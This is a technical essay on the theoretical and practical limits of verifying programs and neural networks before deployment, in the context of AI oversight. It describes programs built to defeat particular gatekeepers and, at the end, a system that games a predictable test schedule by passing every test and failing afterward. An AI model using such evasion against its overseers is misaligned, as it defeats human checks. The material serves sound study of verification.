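Pérez-Acle adapted the proof to gatekeepers in 2026. Suppose that programs may run for at most T steps and must not open a safe in that time. Many real systems set such a budget. The blockchain platform Ethereum, for example, limits the computation in every transaction. The theorem for this case is:

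*A gatekeeper can always decide whether a program obeys the rule by running it for T steps. But for every checker that is always right, and every large enough T, there is a short program on which the checker needs about T steps.*

"About" allows for a constant factor that depends on the checker and the computer. The short program, d, does the following:

1. It obtains its own text, as the program that searches for its own certificate does.
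2. It runs the checker on this text and the number T, without any visible action.
3. If the checker answers "permitted", it opens the safe. If the checker answers "forbidden", it stops.

If the checker answers early enough for d to act before step T, its answer is wrong, whichever answer it gives. A checker that is always right must therefore take too long for d to act by then. Yet d contains only the checker, a few fixed instructions and the number T, which takes 30 binary digits to write when T is a billion. Each extra digit doubles T and so roughly doubles the time the checker needs.

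A checker that runs d for T steps correctly answers "permitted", because d is still waiting for a verdict when the steps run out. But d would open the safe soon afterwards if it could keep running, so the verdict protects the safe only if something stops d at step T.

The same construction works for the secrecy and response rules with a time limit. A certificate from the programmer might spare the checker this work, but nobody knows whether short, quickly checkable certificates always exist. If they did, every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time would belong to *NP*, the class of problems whose yes-answers have such certificates. It is not known whether all of these problems belong to *NP*.

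### Programs without a shortcut

The theorem makes precise one part of Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that some processes have no shortcut. But many programs do have shortcuts. Turing's four-condition machine prints 010101…, so we can tell that its trillionth digit is 1 without running it. A proof can even show what a program does over infinitely many steps. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof implies that the 744-condition machine described earlier never stops.

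Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that no method that is always right has a shortcut for every program, but not that any particular program lacks one. For a single program and budget, someone could run the program once and build the answer into a checker, which could then reply at once. Wolfram also believes that many simple systems are irreducible even though nobody designed them to be hard to predict. The theorem doesn't support this, because it relies on d, which defeats a checker by containing a copy of it.

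### Machines with m bits of memory

A deterministic program confined to m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same actions for ever. Running it for 2^m steps is therefore enough to decide whether it ever opens the safe. With only 100 bits, that could take about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, or 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

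Pérez-Acle derives two limits on how much better a checker could do:

- **Time:** Take programs with about m bits of code and a budget of 2^m steps. Any checker that is always right about them needs about 2^m steps on some of them. These programs may use more than m bits of memory, because they have to run the checker.
- **Memory:** A checker that is always right about programs confined to m bits of memory must use nearly m bits itself, or more. Otherwise, a program could run the checker within its own m bits and do the opposite.

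The second limit means that a small trusted device can't correctly judge every program on a much larger computer, however long it takes. It could still refuse every unsafe program if it also refused some safe ones.

Gumbau Mezquita reaches a related conclusion about a single finite system. If the specification language is expressive enough, checking the system is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that some specifications have no sub-exponential checking method, provided that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE. But P differing from PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time methods, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

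### Checking in advance or running in a sandbox

An overseer can run a program in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that blocks the forbidden operation, instead of checking the program first. Running it for T steps takes about T steps of computation. A check that is always right takes about as long on some programs, so it saves no time in the worst case. A faster check must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. The eBPF verifier, for instance, rejects programs that would take too long to analyse.

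This comparison is with a single run on a single input. The kernel checked each of Necula and Lee's packet filters once, and the filter could then process any number of messages without further checks. A check can therefore be worthwhile even if it takes longer than one run.

### Random programs and programs written to defeat a checker

The theorem concerns the worst case. Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs, mentioned earlier, show how often ordinary tests fail. He generated 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and only 1.6% of them were unsafe. He then tested whether they opened the safe within a fixed number of steps. For the longest programs, the results were:

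| Length of the test | Share of unsafe 24-instruction programs that it missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

The 8-step test missed none of the unsafe 4-instruction programs, and its error rate rose steadily with program length. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, because no unsafe program took more than 123 steps to reach its first violation.

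These figures leave out the programs that Pérez-Acle couldn't classify, which might include some very late violations. The way he generated the programs also made long delays unlikely. A program that counts down from d and then opens the safe does so at step 2d + 3. The random programs could load only numbers from 0 to 7, so a simple countdown would end by step 17. Counting down from 63 takes no more instructions, but it delays the violation to step 129, so a 128-step test would miss it.

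The results were very different for programs written against a particular gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle built a version of d for each of eight gatekeepers and each of eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran d for the whole budget was right every time, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time. One of the seven ran d for half the budget, detected nothing forbidden and returned "permitted", but d opened the safe two steps later. Another always returned "forbidden", so d did nothing and the refusal was unnecessary.

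A program can also defeat a test without being designed to fool any particular checker. The program that opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is false passed a test of a million steps. A similar program, which checks the false claim that every square is below one million, was easy to catch because it opened the safe at step 1,001.

Running the test for longer did not remove one kind of error. To test the secrecy rule, Pérez-Acle ran each program with both values of the secret and compared what the two runs had published after a fixed number of steps. Suppose both runs publish 0 for ever, one every three steps and the other every five. The program obeys the rule, but the test rejects it because one run has usually published more than the other when the test stops. At 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the permitted programs, depending on their length.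 It made 5,433 such mistakes at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096 steps, all on programs that published the same endless sequence at two speeds.

A different test could reject a program only when the two runs publish different values in the same position. That would avoid these mistakes, but the test would pass a program that breaks the rule by publishing 0 for one secret and nothing for the other.

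Short tests therefore work well on random programs but fail on programs written to defeat them. Code from an AI model is unlikely to closely resemble either group. Even a program written without any intent to deceive, such as one that sends a monthly report, may run for billions of steps before it does anything visible.

### Every size of computer

Suppose a vendor wants to certify that a program never opens the safe, however much memory the buyer's computer has. A finite check is enough for each memory size, but there are infinitely many sizes. Gumbau Mezquita's argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, described earlier, implies that no procedure can certify this in general.

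The theorem's proof uses a finite structure that exists exactly when a machine halts. This structure is a grid that records the machine's run, with time along one axis and the tape along the other.

The same idea applies to the safe. A program can simulate a machine M in whatever memory is available, idle if the memory runs out, and open the safe if M halts. If M halts, it uses only a finite amount of memory, so the program opens the safe on every computer with enough memory. If M never halts, the program doesn't open the safe on any computer. Confirming that the program never opens the safe, whatever the memory size, would therefore confirm that M never halts, and no procedure can do that for every M that never halts.

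This rules out only a general method that works for every size of computer, which a buyer with one computer doesn't need. Some programs are easy to certify for all sizes, such as those with no instruction for opening the safe.

### Verifying neural networks

Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) points out that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. The relevant obstacle is that verifying neural networks is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Agarwal credits this result to Katz and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

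A reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, shows why verification is hard. 3-SAT asks whether one can make each variable true or false so that every clause on a list holds, where a typical clause is "x or y or not z". Given such a list, build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

1. For each clause, compute a score. For "x or y or not z", the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z)). It is 1 if x, y and 1 − z add up to at least 1, and less than 1 otherwise.
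2. For each variable x, compute the score 2 ReLU(x − ½) + 2 ReLU(½ − x). It is 1 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and less than 1 otherwise.
3. Output the sum of all the scores.

If the formula has C clauses and V variables, the network's output can reach C + V exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. A method that could always determine whether a network's output stays below a given limit would therefore solve 3-SAT.

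Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations. Within any one combination, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations, which may be small for a particular network.

In Agarwal's own experiment, for example, the aim was to verify that a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs outputs at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. A fast, sound method calculated a guaranteed range for each unit in turn. It confirmed the property for sections covering up to 49% of the square, but not for the whole square. Agarwal presents this as confirmation that no method can be sound, complete (able to certify every acceptable system) and fast. But the result shows only that this method is imprecise. An exact check would be easy, because the 32 ReLUs divide the plane along at most 32 lines, which gives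 at most 529 regions.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many estimates of how long NP-hard problems take relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean, and Anthropic then released its own refutation.

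Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, whose main factor is 2 raised to a multiple of n log log n / √(log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

Proofs of lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis no longer work. For example, researchers had used it to argue that no method for finding k people in a network who all know one another is much faster than trying every group of k. This may still be true, but it needs another proof.

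NP-hardness proofs don't depend on the hypothesis, because the translation from 3-SAT into a neural network is correct no matter how quickly someone can solve 3-SAT. They rule out a polynomial-time method only if P differs from NP, which was still an open question in December 2026. The time-hierarchy theorem and Pérez-Acle's version of it rely on neither assumption.

The new algorithm doesn't automatically speed up the verification of neural networks either. It applies to 3-SAT and closely related problems, and translating another problem into 3-SAT may add so many variables that the gain disappears. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, in practice, the algorithm will never beat the standard method for solving SAT problems.

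### What tests alone can support

When an exact check would take too long, an overseer can test a sample of inputs. If a program fails on at least 0.1% of inputs, the probability that it passes 3,000 independent random tests is at most 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. An overseer who sees no failures in 3,000 such tests can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests.

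The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, so it doesn't limit how often the program fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. It also holds only if the tester recognises every failure and the program behaves the same way outside the tests. Even with a failure rate just below 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail on almost 1,000 of them.

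Agarwal argues that there is a "statistical barrier" to certifying a system on all inputs. For any finite set of tests, an acceptable system and an unacceptable one may give the same answers on every test. A sound tester must then reject both, so it can't certify every acceptable system. Faster computers don't remove this limit, just as they don't help with the incomplete records discussed earlier.

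In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above its threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system is acceptable if its threshold is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for inputs between them, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish the two. Agarwal calculates that a sound tester with n tests may have to reject a range of acceptable thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

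This calculation assumes that the limit for acceptable thresholds is set after the tester has chosen the tests, at the worst position for those tests. A tester who knows beforehand that the limit is 0.05 needs only one test, on the input 0.05. If the answer is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the system is acceptable. If the answer is 0, the tester rejects the system, which is a mistake only if the threshold is exactly 0.05.

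Agarwal's proof covers only methods that query the system on chosen inputs, although Agarwal also claims that the barrier applies to every fast verification method. Someone who can read the system's code may be able to find the threshold there. The barrier is more serious when the code is hidden or too complex to analyse and the system may fail on any single input, with no pattern to suggest which inputs to test.

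A system that changes over time can exploit a predictable test schedule. Gumbau Mezquita constructs one that faces tests 0 to t at stage t. It passes all of these but fails on every later input, and it updates itself before the next test arrives, so it never fails a test. Choosing tests unpredictably would catch this system, but a system that fails on one input in a billion would probably pass thousands of random tests.
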